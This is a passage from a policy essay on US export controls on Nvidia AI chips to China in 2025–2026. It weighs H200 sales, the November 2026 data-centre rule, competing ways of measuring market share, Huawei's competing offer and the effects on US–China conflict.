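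The H200 got much the same reception. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). His department had approved about ten Chinese buyers by then. Moon (2026) reports in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that the two companies received 10,000 each the following month.

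*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten buyers had the same allowance, they could have bought a million chips in total. The two August deliveries came to 2 per cent of that.

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article reports that Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology.

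### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

Export controls traditionally apply to chips that cross a border, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting American chips in a country such as Malaysia and using them over the internet. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

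The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain a licence (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced "SI" models (the White House's abbreviation for superintelligence, in its loose sense). That aim is closer to the strategic-advantage framing than to the market-share one.

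The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there under the licensing deal, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That figure probably leaves out most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since including it would put the average price at only $4,000 a chip. Washington still permitted the sales, so the decision was Nvidia's. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

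### Krishnan against Amodei

Sriram Krishnan and Dario Amodei had disagreed about such sales at the Axios event in September 2025. Krishnan expected them to cost Huawei revenue, and Amodei expected them to help Chinese models win customers. Both could be right, because the same sale could hurt Huawei in the market for chips and help DeepSeek in the market for models.

Nvidia's retreat left room for Chinese chipmakers. Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8 per cent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to 50, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). On those figures, other suppliers' combined share would rise from about 20 to 42 per cent, and Huawei would gain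 less than a third of the share Nvidia lost.

Krishnan's argument assumes that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia would otherwise have bought from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. But China still has too few AI chips to meet demand. Suppose its companies want 2 million a year and its factories can make 1 million. Importing the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong would take no sales from Huawei and would give China 60 per cent more chips. Imports would start to replace Chinese chips only when the combined supply passed 2 million.

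Even during a shortage, imports could force Huawei to lower its prices. They would also keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch later. Krishnan's argument should get stronger as Chinese factories expand. Beijing has behaved as though it accepts the argument, as Axios suggested when Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying the chips.

DeepSeek's history provides some evidence for Amodei's argument. Nvidia designed the H800 to keep its market in China, and DeepSeek used the chip to train R1, which alarmed Washington. The H200 has probably mattered much less so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model, in the same month that Kessler called H200 shipments trivial.

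But Chinese developers had other sources of American chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, or roughly 40 to 50 times the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells the database behind the estimate, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

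Chinese documents also show continuing demand for restricted Nvidia processors. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and investment plans and found over $3 billion of computing projects built around these chips (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, 2026). The total includes buildings, power systems and projects that are still only planned.

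The November rule is a better test of how much American chips matter to Chinese models. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have already warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. They would have little reason to worry if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same numbers. By some measures Huawei's best chips now roughly match the H200, but the H200 first reached customers in 2024, so Huawei would still be about two years behind.

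Phenomenal World argues that R1 shows the controls failed, because DeepSeek either built it without restricted American chips, which would mean China does not need them, or obtained them illegally, which would mean the controls do not work. This argument omits the most likely possibility, that the controls slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

Amodei probably has the better argument about the effect of sales while the shortage lasts, but that does not settle whether withholding chips is safer. Zvi Mowshowitz made a harsher version of Amodei's case in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), accusing the administration of giving away America's lead in computing power for "some temporary market share". In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected that urging Washington to race more effectively was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation.

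### Ways to measure market share

Each country's share depends heavily on what officials count. The table gives four measures. The first is Bernstein's forecast. The second is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on data on a fraction of the world's large computing clusters. The third comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to access many companies' models. The fourth comes from a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

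| Measure | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales within China | 8% (Nvidia alone) | 50% (Huawei alone) | 2026, forecast |
| Computing power in large AI clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 2025 |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | Most of the rest | 13% (open models alone) | Year to late 2025 |
| Downloads of open models | 16% | 17% | Year to August 2025 |

The last three rows are about a year old or older, and Chinese models have improved considerably since then.

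David Sacks set his 80 per cent target in terms of computing power, but he wanted to count chips by who made them, while Epoch AI counts them by where they are. By Sacks's method, Nvidia chips smuggled into China bring the United States closer to the target, even though they help Chinese developers as much as legal ones would. Counting by location has a different problem, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

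Krishnan preferred to count tokens. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* goes further and treats tokens as the main output of the AI industry and a source of national power. However, tokens are not equally valuable. A model that reasons at length might use ten times as many tokens as another to reach the same answer, and so look ten times as popular. OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and nearly everyone in China.

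Measuring market share by revenue makes expensive suppliers look stronger. Suppose Chinese models process 80 per cent of the world's tokens at $1 per million, and American models process the rest at $10 per million. The American companies would collect 71 per cent of the revenue, so officials in Washington and Beijing could each truthfully report that their own country was winning.

Downloads may be the least informative measure, because a single download can serve a million people or none. CSIS notes that many American companies are trying Chinese open models but running them on American platforms. The Chinese model gains a download, but an American cloud company earns the revenue, very likely using American chips. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so an American chipmaker may soon own the main site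 for distributing Chinese models.

None of these measures is quite right for judging stability, because none shows how quickly customers could replace a supplier that cut them off. A country could sell something irreplaceable despite having a small share of the market, or have a large share but customers who could switch suppliers within a week.

### Selling the American stack to other countries

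The administration's main effort to win customers outside China is the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries packages that cover the whole AI stack. The Export-Import Bank supports the program with loans, guarantees and insurance. The government's development finance agency reports that partner governments now request investment in data centres more than in anything else.

There is little evidence that the programme has produced results. CSIS describes financing offers and agreements between governments, but says they have yet to form a broader strategy. The Commerce Department has authorised large chip purchases by G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. But both purchases are part of wider American dealings with the Gulf, so it is hard to credit the programme with either one, or to say that China would otherwise have won the business.

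China's Huawei also offers governments a package of data centres, cloud services, chips, training and maintenance, and it often already runs their telephone networks. CSIS points out that a weaker chip can still be attractive if it comes in an affordable package from a familiar supplier. Huawei is building these relationships in markets including Brazil and Indonesia, which both now need special American licences under the November rule. The rule is meant to keep chips from Chinese companies, but it may give Huawei customers, much as Sacks complained that Biden's diffusion rule would.

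### What drove the changes in policy

Lobbying explains more of the sequence than the market-share framing, which cannot account for Washington tightening the rules while it was still promoting exports of the American stack. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025. Within a few months, Huang had changed Trump's mind about the H20.

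Huang resigned the week before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as a sign that the affair was influencing policy. The Journal also called the rule "long-awaited", so the resignation probably affected its timing more than its content. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales.

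The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, American officials postponed a security measure to protect a trade truce.

Beijing could use rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics, to put pressure on Washington. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In early October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

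Money for the government was a minor consideration by comparison, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a tiny sum in the federal budget. The sales also mattered little to Nvidia's finances. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Even if it had made all its H200 sales to China in that quarter, they would have been about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter without any data-centre chip sales to China. It is therefore hard to argue that American companies need Chinese customers to pay for their research, although Huang worried about losing the market permanently.

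The framing probably mattered most as a justification. It gave officials a patriotic reason to approve sales that Nvidia wanted and that trade negotiators found useful. Without it, Trump might have found the H20 reversal harder to defend, but he would still have faced Huang's lobbying and the dispute over rare earths.

### Whether the trade made conflict less likely

The sales did not visibly ease tension. Beijing responded to the H20 reversal by telling companies not to buy the chips, and less than three months later it announced its rare-earth controls. The Shenzhen meeting was very friendly, even though Washington had tightened its rules three days earlier. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not define them, and the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at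 Third Summit* (2026). Disputes over chips and rare earths remained unresolved. China may still retaliate, and the truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng notes.

Chip restrictions became something to bargain with. A restriction that officials are willing to trade away is less frightening than one they think their survival depends on. The two governments responded to each other with licences, purchase bans and mineral controls, without using force. But Beijing has learned that threatening the supply of rare earths can get an American control suspended, so both governments now have reason to find more ways to hurt each other before the next negotiation.

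The repeated reversals may have done more harm than consistently selling chips or consistently withholding them would have. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked one chip, allowed it, allowed a much better one and then tightened its rules again. Copeland argues that a dependent state becomes dangerous when it expects trade to end, and American policy gave China little reason to expect trade to last. Beijing responded by avoiding dependence and is now pushing even harder for self-reliance, Kok and colleagues report.

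Self-reliance also has mixed effects. If China made its own advanced chips, it would have less to fear from an American embargo, and so less reason to do something desperate to prevent one. But it would also lose less if a war over Taiwan destroyed the island's chip factories, which would weaken one of the current deterrents to an attack.
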